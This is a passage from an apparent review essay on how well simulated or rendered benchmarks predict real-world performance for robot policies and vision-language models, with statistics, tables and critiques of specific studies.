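Spearman's ρ doesn't reflect the size of a mistake. If B's real score were 25 instead of 50, choosing B would lose 35 points instead of 10, but ρ would still be 0.5. The *mean maximum rank violation*, introduced with the robot simulator SIMPLER, does reflect it. For each model, it takes the largest gap in real scores between that model and any other that simulation places on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all the models, so zero is best. The result here is (10 + 10 + 0) / 3, or 6.7 points, and it would be 23.3 points if B's real score were 25.

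None of the three requires simulated and real scores to match. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was generally 7 to 14 points below real success, but the comparison between policies was still correct. That is good enough for choosing a policy but not for guaranteeing a specific success rate, such as 90%.

### A robot in a room and in its replica

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested nine navigation models on a wheeled robot in a real room and in a 3D scan of the same room. They arranged cardboard obstacles in the 6.5 by 10 metre room in three layouts. The robot was given the coordinates of its goal and had to stop within 20 centimetres of it. Each model attempted 15 journeys three times in the room and three times in the simulator Habitat, from the same starting points. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the 405 simulated runs took less than a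 minute.

The first test used settings close to those of a 2019 competition held in Habitat. The Pearson correlation between success in simulation and success in the real room was only 0.18. Nearly every model reached its goal almost every time in simulation, while success in the room varied widely, so the simulated scores did little to show which model was better. A second score, which gives less credit when a model succeeds by a roundabout route, had a correlation of 0.60.

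Part of the trouble was that when the virtual robot hit an obstacle, Habitat slid it along the surface instead of stopping it. Habitat also measured the slide as a straight line from start to finish, so a route could appear to cut through a wall and come out shorter than the shortest real path. Models had learned to exploit this. The real robot stops when its bump sensors touch something. In simulation, one model trained with sliding scored 80 for path efficiency under the competition settings and 44 with sliding switched off. It scored 58 in the real room.

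Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best had no sliding and no random error:

| | Competition settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, success | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Pearson correlation, path efficiency | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Wrongly ordered pairs, path efficiency (of 36) | 9 | 5 |
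| Mean maximum rank violation, path efficiency (calculated from the published averages) | about 11 points | about 4 points |

The tuned figures probably overstate a little how well the simulator predicts real performance, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine models and the same room. They had an independent reason to switch off sliding, since real robots don't slide. Removing the random error is harder to justify, because real wheels slip. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was wrong.

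Low correlation didn't lead to the wrong choice of model in this case. Even under the competition settings, the model with the best path efficiency in the real room also came first in simulation, but its one-point lead there, 81 to 80, is not much to rely on.

### Recent results side by side

Newer studies of robot arms differ widely in how well simulated scores predict real ones. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a Pearson correlation of 0.91, using simulations built from panoramic photographs of the real scene. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58 across nine models. Three more studies help explain the spread. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) built replicas from video. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the simulator with a model that generates video of what the robot would see.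 *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators using the same five policies.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies, from the same starting conditions | Pearson 0.99, Spearman 0.97 |
| Lu and colleagues | Four learning methods at four levels of difficulty, averaged over three tasks | Pearson 0.91 |
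| Ranawaka and colleagues | Three or five policies on each of seven tasks | Mean Pearson 0.91, mean maximum rank violation 1.8 points |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | Five policies on matched tasks in three simulators | Mean Spearman 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 |
| Liu and colleagues | Nine policies on two sets of tasks, with six tasks in common | Spearman 0.18 to 0.58 |

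Some of this spread comes from the choice of measure, since the range of 0.18 to 0.58 covers three ways of scoring the same runs. By the published scores, ρ is 0.58 for success and 0.18 for the furthest progress a robot made towards finishing. The Pearson correlation for progress is 0.75, because one policy, π0.5, is far ahead of the others in both settings. Without π0.5, it drops to 0.32. The contrast with *WorldComposer* remains, since the 16 averages behind its 0.91 also give a rank correlation of about 0.92.

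The rank violation can mislead in the opposite direction. For success, the scores from Liu and colleagues give a violation of about 2 points, almost the same as in *SimFoundry*, although the rankings agree much less well. The violation is small because eight of the nine policies succeeded in under 5 per cent of real runs, and mistakes in ranking policies with such similar real scores add little to it. A few lucky runs could also change the order of those scores.

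### Replicas, cloth and small samples

How closely the simulation copies the real setup seems to matter a lot. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) describes two simulated versions of one robot's workspace. The careful version had objects of the right size, hand-set physics and a purpose-made scan, while the other followed a standard open-source procedure. The careful version's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with real scores and an average error of 7 points, compared with 0.51 and 17.5 points for the other. Kadian and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. When they deleted 5 per cent of the triangles in their scanned room, the correlation fell by 23 per cent.

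Liu and colleagues compared settings that were much less alike. The real and simulated leaderboards share only six tasks, so a policy's rank could differ between them just because it was better at the tasks on one of them. Liu and colleagues also measured progress with a model that scores a video of each run, and that model may score rendered and real video differently.

Contact between objects is another source of disagreement. On the six shared tasks, Liu and colleagues found smaller gaps for filling a pen holder, stacking bowls and sweeping blocks than for hanging mugs and inserting tubes, which need precise alignment. The detailed results in *WorldComposer* show how an average can hide such differences:

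| Average success (per cent) | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Setting tableware | 56 | 58 |
| Opening a microwave | 59 | 71 |
| Folding cloth | 47 | 28 |
| All three | 54 | 52 |

Simulation made the cloth task easier than it was in reality and the microwave task harder. These errors cancel, so the combined scores look better calibrated than the scores for either task. Simulation predicted the ranking of the four methods more reliably than their scores. At each level of difficulty, the order matched the real one, apart from one tie.

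Lu and colleagues also compared methods rather than finished models. They trained each method on 100 simulated demonstrations for the simulated test and, separately, on 50 real ones for the real test. Their correlation therefore shows that methods that learn well in simulation also tend to learn well from real demonstrations, but not that one trained model would score similarly on both tests, which is what score transfer usually means.

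A high correlation can also arise by chance when few models are tested. If the simulated and real scores of three models are unrelated and normally distributed, their Pearson correlation will still exceed 0.9 about one time in seven. With nine models, that happens about one time in 2,000. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* that the ten pairings of task and policy behind the 0.90 and 0.51 above are too few to tell the two correlations apart.

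Running each model more often gives more accurate scores but doesn't increase the number of models compared. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) uses 3,876 runs of only five saved models. Two ways of choosing test conditions in simulation each ordered eight of the ten pairs of models correctly. One had a slightly lower rank violation, 5.6 points against 6.4, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −9 to +10 points.

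The meaning of a correlation between simulated and real scores also depends on what each data point represents. In *FabricBench* (2026), a test of handling cloth, a rank correlation of 0.94 comes from one policy on six tasks. Tasks that were hard in simulation tended to be hard in reality, but a result from one policy can't show whether simulation can pick the better of two. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.26 to 0.99, even though it accounts only for random variation between runs and not for the choice of tasks.

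Many studies pool models and tasks when they correlate simulated scores with real ones. *H2RBench* (2026), for example, calculates its correlations across 16 method-task pairs. Pooling can hide a complete failure to rank models. Suppose models A and B score 90 and 80 on an easy task in simulation, but 80 and 90 in reality. On a hard task, they score 20 and 10 in simulation, but 10 and 20 in reality. The Pearson correlation over the four points is 0.96, yet on both tasks the better model in simulation is the worse one in reality. It is safer to calculate agreement between models separately for each task, as Ranawaka and colleagues did, although that leaves only a few points per task.

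### Failing for the same reasons

Two policies can have the right overall ranking in simulation for the wrong reasons. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* therefore also covers how policies fail. The researchers changed the lighting or image quality, the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the objects themselves. For each policy, they rated the least damaging change 0 and the most damaging 1, with the other two in between. They then averaged over the policies:

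| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Mean Spearman for rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 | |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested | 0.40 |

REALM has the most realistic pattern of failures and also ranks policies most accurately, but a comparison of three simulators can only suggest that the two are related. The averages also hide large differences between conditions. For the same five policies, VLA-Arena's rank correlation was 1 when the wording changed and 0 when the appearance changed. REALM and VLA-Arena were equally good at identifying the best policy, which each did in three of the four conditions.

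Training the policies on 10 demonstrations per task in REALM raised the simulator's mean rank correlation with real scores from 0.70 to 0.88. One explanation is that unfamiliarity with the simulator lowers the scores of policies that haven't had this training, and lowers some more than others. With 20 demonstrations per task, however, the pattern of failures was less realistic than with no training in the simulator.

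### What carries over to questions about images

The three measures work just as well for VLMs, and so does the design used by Kadian and colleagues. Researchers could photograph a truck and a tree, rebuild the scene in a game engine and ask the same models the same questions about both versions. A single journey by the robot took about six minutes and needed a person watching, while a VLM can answer a question in seconds, so a study of VLMs should test many more than five models. It could also check whether each model gets the same questions wrong in both versions, which is a stricter test than comparing total scores.

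Questions about still images avoid several causes of disagreement between simulated and real scores in robot tests. The simulator doesn't have to reproduce how cloth folds or how a tube fits. A robot's small mistake early in a run also changes what its camera records next, so errors build up, whereas a VLM gets the same image whatever it answers. Correlations for folding cloth, whether high or low, are therefore poor guides to how well simulated scores would predict real ones on questions about left and right.

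Differences in appearance remain, and better-looking images don't necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues cite the WorldArena study, in which the visual quality of generated worlds was only weakly to moderately related to their usefulness for robots.

A model can learn to use quirks of a scene generator, such as a dishwasher that is always the same size, although nothing in a still image corresponds exactly to sliding along a wall. The navigation models had trained in Habitat, so the closest parallel is a VLM fine-tuned on scenes from the generator that produces the test.

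The high figures for replicas are the hardest to apply to other benchmarks. *WorldComposer* and *SimFoundry* copy particular places, but the forests and deserts in SpaRRTa aren't copies of real places. Comparing scores on a benchmark like SpaRRTa with scores on an existing set of photographs is more like Liu and colleagues' comparison of two leaderboards, which had different scenes and tasks. If the rendered and photographic tests also follow different conventions for "in front of", a model's scores on them can differ even when it perceives both scenes equally well.

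Rendered scenes can help estimate a model's performance on photographs if scores on the two agree well. Li and colleagues' SureSim method estimates real performance by combining many simulated runs with a few paired real ones. Researchers could do the same with thousands of rendered questions and a few hundred labelled photographs. The gain in precision depends on how well the paired results agree. When the correlation was low, the combined estimate was no more precise than one from the real runs alone.

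## Do models that do well on rendered scenes do well on photographs?

Models that differ widely in ability tend to rank in the same order on rendered scenes and photographs. For models of similar ability, there is little good evidence either way. Most studies compare rendered scenes with photographs of different subjects, test only a few models, or use so few photographs that much of the ranking is due to chance.

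### Why matched pairs are the best evidence

A matched pair is a rendered image and a photograph of the same layout, with the same question asked about both. If a model scores 80 per cent on a rendered test and 60 per cent on a photographic test that shows different places, the drop could come from differences in appearance, content, selection or task. Matched pairs change only the appearance and keep the other three the same.

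Matched pairs also let researchers compare answers question by question, which can show differences that total scores don't. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right on the rendered scenes and 70 right on the matching photographs. They could be the same 70 questions. But if success on a rendered scene were unrelated to success on its photograph, the model would get only about 49 questions (70 per cent of 70) right in both versions.

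*SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares a real robot arm with a simulated copy of its workspace. One policy was trained on real demonstrations and run on the real arm, while another was trained and run in simulation. With familiar objects, most failures in both settings were mistakes in placing the object (69 per cent of real failures and 62 per cent of simulated ones). Despite this overall similarity, paired attempts had the same outcome only 66 per cent of the time, and when both failed, they failed in the same way 47 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement must come from using two different policies, and a robot can also succeed once and fail the next time under the same conditions.

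Matched sets for VLMs are rare because they take a lot of work. Someone has to put real objects exactly where the program put the virtual ones, or measure a real scene and model it. *WorldMirror* (2026) describes an automatic way to do the second, starting from videos of robots at work. In a check on 17 objects, the method reproduced the distances between objects better than the alternatives, but it had no consistent advantage on other spatial measures. Small errors matter because moving a cup a few centimetres can change which of two cups is nearer.

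*EmbodimentSemantic* (2026) comes close to a matched set, with simulated and real tabletops that have similar objects and camera positions but different layouts. Its exact scores for VLMs come from the simulated scenes, where the simulator supplies the ground truth.

### Chess pieces on a screen and on a table

In *BYO-Eval*, Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) made matched pairs by rendering chess scenes in Blender and rebuilding 80 of them on a real board, with ten scenes for each number of pieces from one to eight. A chessboard suits this method because its squares show exactly where each piece belongs.

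They asked eight VLMs how many pieces were on the board, wording the prompt in six ways. For each model, they averaged the results for each number of pieces, which gave eight averages for the rendered boards and eight for the real ones. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets:

| Model | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Mistral Small 3.1, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.2 Vision | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
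| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Arnould and colleagues conclude that for the more advanced models, results on rendered boards are a strong proxy for counting real objects in orderly scenes. But the correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The researchers describe the averages they correlate as the models' predictions in one place and as their accuracies in another. If they are predictions, a high correlation is almost guaranteed. A model that counted perfectly on rendered boards and added two to every real one would have a correlation of 1, although its accuracy would be 100 per cent on the rendered boards and zero on the real ones. If they are accuracies, the correlation means that the numbers of pieces that are hard to count on rendered boards are also hard to count on real ones.

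Under either reading, each correlation describes a single model, so it can't show whether the model that counts best on rendered boards also counts best on real ones.

Counting and judging position are also different skills. On rendered boards with one to four pieces, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1 both counted correctly 75 per cent of the time. But when asked for the position of a single piece on a four-by-four board, Mistral was right 82 per cent of the time and Scout 29 per cent. Scout kept naming rows and columns beyond the edge of the board, probably because it treated the board as a standard eight-by-eight one. So even if counting scores on rendered scenes and photographs agreed perfectly, position scores might not.

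Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, allow a comparison between models, although their photographs don't match their rendered scenes. They asked four VLMs to count objects in the original images, then again with three horizontal lines drawn across each image and an instruction to scan it in order. The rendered scenes each contained 10 to 20 of the objects to be counted, and the photographs came from an existing counting dataset.

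| Exact counts (per cent) | Rendered 3D scenes | Rendered, with lines | Photographs | Photographs, with lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 31 | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14 | 36 | 29 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9 | 27 | 19 | 17 |

Claude came first on the rendered scenes by a small margin but last on the photographs, where its score of 2 per cent was far below the others. The other three models ranked in the same order on both.

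The lines helped much less on photographs. GPT-4o gained 16 points on rendered scenes and 6 on photographs, while Qwen gained 18 on rendered scenes but lost about 2 on photographs. Testing only on rendered scenes would have overstated how well the method works on photographs.

### A thousand photographs of Lego

Kargin and colleagues provide the closest thing to a matched test for judging direction. They took 1,000 photographs of three Lego objects under varied lighting and labelled each "left", "right", "front" or "back" from the viewpoint of a human figure. This is SpaRRTa's allocentric task, but with toys instead of trees and trucks, and different layouts.

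Two probes were trained on each encoder's features for about 800 of the photographs. One had already been trained on SpaRRTa's rendered scenes, and the other started from scratch. The table gives each encoder's accuracy with the multi-map probe, and its rank in brackets. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Encoder | Rendered scenes, average | Photographs, probe started on rendered scenes | Photographs, probe started from scratch |
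|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 76.7 (1) | 67.0 (1) | 65.1 |
| DINO-v2 (large) | 74.9 (2) | 56.9 (7) | 47.7 |
| MAE | 70.7 (3) | 66.1 (2) | 44.0 |
| DINOv3 | 70.7 (4) | 63.5 (3) | 50.5 |
| DINO-v2 (base) | 69.7 (5) | 52.3 (11) | 44.1 |
| CroCo v2 | 67.5 (6) | 61.5 (5) | 43.1 |
| CroCo | 67.4 (7) | 54.1 (8=) | 45.9 |
| MaskFeat | 67.3 (8) | 53.2 (10) | 35.8 |
| DINO-v2 (base, second version) | 67.1 (9) | 54.1 (8=) | 44.5 |
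| SPA | 64.9 (10) | 58.7 (6) | 44.0 |
| DINO | 63.7 (11) | 61.9 (4) | 63.3 |
| DeiT | 56.9 (12) | 48.6 (13) | 42.2 |
| CLIP | 53.4 (13) | 51.4 (12) | 47.7 |

Training the probes on rendered scenes first helped for 12 of the 13 encoders, and the average gain across all 13 was 10 points. MAE gained 22 points, while DINO lost just over one. The probes evidently learned something from rendered scenes that was of some use on photographs. But this is training transfer for a small classifier, and every probe also trained on photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how well a probe trained only on rendered scenes would do. Some of the gain may also come from longer training.

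The test set was small. Most of the scores are whole numbers out of 109, so there were probably about that many test photographs. For an encoder that is right 60 per cent of the time, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 109) ≈ 0.047,

or nearly 5 percentage points. VGGT's gain of 1.8 points amounts to two photographs. MAE's gain is far too large to be luck of this kind.

The Spearman correlation between the ranks in the first two columns, calculated from the published accuracies, is 0.62, or 0.58 if each encoder's ranks in the five environments are averaged. VGGT comes first on both, but DINO rises from eleventh place to fourth, and the base version of DINO-v2 falls from fifth to eleventh. Much of the agreement comes from CLIP and DeiT, which do badly on both. Without them the correlation is 0.38. When the probes are trained from scratch on the photographs, the correlation across all 13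 encoders is only 0.26.

With so few encoders, the 95 per cent interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Random error in the scores also lowers the correlation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of rendered scores × reliability of photographic scores).

*Reliability* is the share of the variance between encoders that isn't random error. The 13 scores on photographs have a variance of 35 squared percentage points, and random error alone would produce about 22, so their reliability is about 13/35, or 0.37. The rendered scores come from thousands of images, so their reliability is close to 1. Even if the encoders' true abilities on the two kinds of image matched perfectly, the expected correlation would be about √0.37, or 0.61. That figure is probably too low, because all the encoders were tested on the same photographs and some of their random error is therefore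 shared. An observed correlation of 0.62 could mean almost any level of agreement from weak to near-perfect.

The photographs may also have been easier than the rendered scenes, even though scores on them were lower. Trained from scratch, VGGT's probe reached 65 per cent on photographs with about 800 training images, but only 49 per cent on new rendered desert scenes with 500. The averages in the first column are higher mainly because those probes had thousands of training images.

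### Agreement with other tests

Kargin and colleagues also compared SpaRRTa with existing tests on real images. Two of these tests use photographs of objects to measure how well depth and camera position can be estimated from an encoder's features. Across the 13 encoders, SpaRRTa's allocentric scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.66 with the depth scores (R² = 0.43) and 0.58 with the camera position scores (R² = 0.34).

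The researchers call this relationship strong, but 13 encoders are too few to establish that. The 95 per cent intervals run from about 0.16 to 0.89 for depth and from 0.05 to 0.86 for camera position. The effective sample is even smaller, because three encoders are versions of DINO-v2, VGGT started as a copy of one of them, and two are versions of CroCo. It would be fairer to call the relationship moderate and very uncertain. CroCo, CroCo v2 and SPA estimated camera position better than expected from their SpaRRTa scores, probably because they had trained on several views of the same scene.

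By contrast, SpaRRTa's scores had almost no correlation with how well the encoders distinguish types of aircraft and species of flower, which suggests that the benchmark isn't just measuring how good an encoder is in general. But the small sample limits this conclusion too, because an observed correlation of zero across 13 encoders is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.55 and 0.55.

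General ability is harder to rule out when the models differ greatly in size. *SYNCR* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 4,000 questions about sets of rendered videos, such as which object is closest to another when two cameras film the same event. Across 17 open models, scores on this test had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with scores on two tasks that use real videos. These are the highest correlations for VLMs here, and 17 models are enough to rule out a weak relationship. However, the models range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at most things. Ghazanfari and colleagues warn that general skill with video could explain the agreement. Comparing the scores with those on a task unrelated to space, like the flower test, would help to show whether it does.

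If scores on rendered scenes and photographs correlate because both reflect general ability, a rendered test may still be enough to tell a very weak model from a very strong one. But when two models are equally good overall, that correlation gives no reason to expect the test to show which is better at judging positions.

*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports a similar result for street scenes, using 50 photorealistic synthetic images and 50 photographs. Models agreed with people's descriptions less often on the synthetic images, but they ranked in the same order on both sets. This suggests that a rendered test can understate how well models do and still rank them correctly. But the two sets show different scenes, and the questions cover many aspects of a street besides where things are.

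### When scores are no better than guessing

A rendered test can't predict how well models do on photographs if every model is guessing. In *Mind the Gap*, Stogiannidis, McDonagh and Tsaftaris (2025) tested VLMs on both artificial images and photographs. (They say they tested 13 models but list scores for 15.) The artificial images are puzzles drawn by programs. In one, the model sees white shapes built from cubes and has to say which of four is a rotated copy of the one at the top. The photographs come with multiple-choice questions about relations such as "right of" or "touching".

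On the harder rotation puzzles, the 15 models scored between 20 and 29.5 per cent, where guessing would average 25. If they had all guessed on the 200 questions, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 3.1 points, and it was actually 3.4. Almost all the differences between models could therefore be luck, and the models would probably rank differently on a second set of 200 puzzles.

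On the photographs, by contrast, InternVL2.5-26B scored 71 per cent, GPT-4o 67 and the smallest model 30, where chance is again 25. GPT-4o came second on the photographs and joint last on the harder rotation puzzles, but all 15 models were guessing on those puzzles, so the difference isn't evidence that scores fail to transfer. If the models had been close to chance on the photographs as well, both rankings would have been random, and even a high correlation between them would have been a coincidence.

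To test whether the puzzles' artificial look was to blame for low scores, Stogiannidis and colleagues used image-generation models to make more natural-looking pictures. For one picture, of a rabbit in a meadow, models had to say which way the rabbit would face if it turned around. InternVL2.5-26B did much better on these pictures than on the cube shapes, while some other models did about equally badly on both. But reversing the direction a rabbit faces is simpler than matching a rotated shape, so the improvement may have little to do with how the pictures look.

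### Photographs that only reasoning models could handle

*Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* argues against relying on rendered tests. Its main example is CLEVR, on which models have scored close to the maximum for years while still struggling with similar questions about real images. But those models had generally trained on CLEVR's own questions. Their failure on photographs shows the danger of training for one generator, but it is weaker evidence about a general-purpose VLM that has never trained on the rendered test.

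RocketScience, the photographic test that goes with this argument, is well controlled. It has 482 new captioned photographs, arranged in pairs such as "a chair to the left of a table" and "a table to the left of a chair". In many of the left-right pairs, the second photograph is a mirror image of the first. For each pair, the model has to choose the correct caption for each photograph and the correct photograph for each caption, and it scores a point only if all four answers are correct.

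| All four answers correct (per cent) | Answering directly | Told to reason step by step | Trained to reason before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 51 | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 44 | |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | | | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 83 |
| o4-mini | | | 89 |

People scored 95 per cent. The published chance score of 17 per cent applies to models that rate how well each caption fits each picture. A VLM that guessed all four answers independently would succeed one time in 16, or about 6 per cent, so GPT-4o's 19 per cent was better than guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored zero, as would a model that always chose the first option.

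GPT-4o went wrong mostly in working out the answer from the objects' positions, rather than in finding the objects. When asked to draw boxes around them in the left-right pictures, it put the boxes in the right order more than 90 per cent of the time, almost as often as o4-mini.

RocketScience has no rendered scenes, so it can't show whether scores on them predict scores on photographs. It does show that prompting can change a score substantially, since telling GPT-4o to reason raised its score on the same photographs by 32 points. In Minecraft, reasoning lowered one model's score for camera rotation. If researchers compare a score on rendered scenes from one paper with a score on photographs from another, a difference in prompting could easily outweigh any effect of the images.

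### The models of late 2026

Newer models do very well on some photographic tests, and at least one rendered test is now harder for them. In *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model is given one image and a description of how an object would move, then has to answer a question about the resulting scene, such as whether a chair would hide a lamp after moving to the left. The rendered half shows rooms from the home simulator AI2-THOR, and the real half shows tabletops from recordings of robots.

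GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 60 per cent on the rendered rooms and 90 per cent on the real tabletops. Claude Fable 5.1, at its lowest setting, scored 57 and 85 per cent. Both models did better on the real scenes, whereas the usual complaint is that synthetic scenes make models look too good. People also did better on the real scenes, scoring 77 per cent on them and 64 per cent on the rendered ones.

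The six types of question that appear in both halves help to explain the difference:

| Per cent correct | GPT-6 Astra, rendered rooms | GPT-6 Astra, real tabletops | People, rendered rooms | People, real tabletops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 98 | 95 | 87 | 87 |
| Which object is closer | 75 | 94 | 71 | 88 |
| Whether something is hidden | 74 | 87 | 80 | 74 |
| Whether something is near | 62 | 89 | 47 | 81 |
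| How many objects are near | 40 | 82 | 50 | 64 |
| Which three objects are closest | 23 | 95 | 25 | 87 |

GPT-6 Astra did equally well on both kinds of image when asked about left and right. Its largest drops were on questions about distance, and people had trouble with most of the same questions. The most likely reason is the layout. A camera looking down at a table shows the distances between objects almost as a map would, while a camera in a room captures furniture at many depths, with some pieces partly hidden. The figures for people are rough because they include only 120 answers for the rendered half. But if people also find the rendered rooms harder, the main cause is unlikely to be a quirk in how the model processes rendered images.

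Rankings on the two halves agree moderately, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65. This is calculated from the published scores of 12 models, with the proprietary ones at their lowest reasoning setting. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra take the top two places on both halves, in opposite orders. The nine open models scored not far above chance, with 41 to 51 per cent on the rendered rooms (chance is 36) and 41 to 50 per cent on the real tabletops (chance is 38). The correlation among these nine is only 0.27. For example, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 ranks third of the nine on the rendered rooms and last on the tabletops, but its tabletop score is only four points below that of the second-placed model.

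## Does training on simulated scenes improve answers about real images and video?

Training on simulated scenes can improve a model's answers about real images and video, but mostly on the kinds of question included in the training. The gains are usually smaller on real images than on rendered ones, and scores on some types of question fall.

### What a training gain can prove

If training on rendered pictures of trucks and trees improves a model's answers about photographs, the two tests must have something in common, but not necessarily spatial skill. The model may have learned to work out which direction is a bystander's left. It may have learned to answer with a single letter instead of a sentence that the marking program couldn't read. Or it may have stopped answering "front" too often, as some models do on both rendered and real images. All three changes would raise the score on photographs,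 but only the first would suggest that the rendered test measures spatial reasoning.

One way to separate these explanations is to train a second copy of the model on the same pictures and questions with the answers shuffled. That copy can learn the format and how often each answer comes up, but not where things are. Anything the properly trained model gains beyond it must come from the match between pictures and answers. Other controls answer narrower questions:

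| Control | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Ask the same questions in another format | Whether the gain depends on the format |
| Ask types of question that the training left out | Whether the model learned something general |
| Count how often the model gives each answer, before and after | Whether it lost a bias |
| Test the trained model without pictures | Whether it learned patterns in the text |
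| Train on equally many photographs | What is lost by using rendered images |

Researchers can also vary the quality of the training data. *Synthetic Physics as Supervision* trained Qwen3-VL-30B on 14,597 simulated scenes of solid objects and fluids, and its score on PhysBench, a test of physical understanding, rose from 40.7 to 47.6 per cent. The gains were larger when the physical quality of the training data was higher, which would be surprising if the model had learned only how to format its answers. But PhysBench covers much more than the locations of objects.

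A simple measure of transfer is the *share of the gain carried over*:

share = (gain on real images) / (gain on rendered images).

If training adds 20 points on rendered images and 5 on photographs, the share of the gain that transfers is 25 per cent. This measure is rough because a model that already scores 90 per cent on the rendered test can gain at most 10 points there, which can make its share look large. The two tests may also differ in difficulty or in the number of options per question.

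### Two objects on a bare surface

Pang and Shi fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM, on images from FORG3D. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested the model on new rendered images and on real images from 3DSRBench, the benchmark that had supplied their question templates. They also made a second training set with AI-painted backgrounds.

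| Per cent correct | Chance | Rendered, before | After plain scenes | After painted backgrounds | Real, before | After plain scenes | After painted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front or back | 50 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| Left or right | 50 | 52.2 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.6 |
| Viewpoint (four directions) | 25 | 23.5 | 45.3 | 50.0 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 38.5 |
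| All questions | | 34.6 | 46.3 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 47.0 |

Only answers to the viewpoint questions improved clearly. After training on plain scenes, the model gained 21.8 points on these questions with rendered images and 6.4 points with real ones, or 29 per cent as much. With painted backgrounds, the gain on real images was 42 per cent of the gain on rendered ones. Across all questions, these figures fell to only about 2 per cent for plain scenes and 11 per cent for painted backgrounds, because the model got worse at telling front from back in real images.

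The percentages imply about 343 real viewpoint questions, so the gain of 6.4 points amounts to 22 questions, which could conceivably be luck. The gain of 11.1 points with painted backgrounds amounts to 38 questions, which is less likely to be luck.

The trained model couldn't tell left from right, even in new pictures from the same generator. Its progress on the viewpoint questions is therefore puzzling, because left and right are two of their four options. It may have learned to tell whether something was off to the side or in line with the viewer, but not in which of the two directions. A model like that would score 50 per cent on all three types of question, and the scores on rendered images after training were between 43 and 52. One could check this by counting how often the model's wrong answers were the exact opposite of the right one.

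Pang and Shi suggest that the model lost some of its ability to tell front from back as it adapted to harder questions. But it did no better than chance on front-back questions about rendered images either, so it had no new skill to carry over. The drop on real images was about 19 questions out of 344, and some of it may be luck.

The model did better after training on the set with painted backgrounds than on the plain set, even though the painted set was smaller (20,652 images instead of 31,986). Varied backgrounds may have stopped the model from relying on the bare surface. But the difference on real viewpoint questions is only 16 answers. Pang and Shi also do not say clearly whether they started this training from the original model or from the one they had already trained. If they started from the trained one, the extra training could explain the improvement.

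### Coloured shapes and photographs

In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) trained models on much simpler pictures, each with one flat shape on a black background. The task was only to identify which of nine regions of the picture contained the shape, such as "top left" or "center right". It didn't involve 3D scenes, depth or viewpoint. The training set had 1,296 pictures of white shapes and coloured plus signs, and the synthetic test used coloured circles, triangles, squares and stars.

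For the real test, Rizzoli and colleagues wrote 8,548 questions about photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They asked only about things that appeared once in a photograph, such as "Where is the person?" They also trained each model on 1,296 questions about COCO photographs, balanced by position and type of object. The table gives averages over five training runs:

| Per cent correct | Shapes, before → after training on shapes | Photographs, before → after training on shapes | Share carried over | Photographs, after training on photographs |
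|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42 → 100 | 30 → 43 | 22% | 67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67 → 100 | 45 → 65 | 61% | 64 |
| Molmo | 62 → 96 | 37 → 58 | 62% | 45 |
| Qwen2-VL | 61 → 99 | 39 → 60 | 55% | 61 |
| CLIP | 12 → 100 | 22 → 22 | 0% | 36 |

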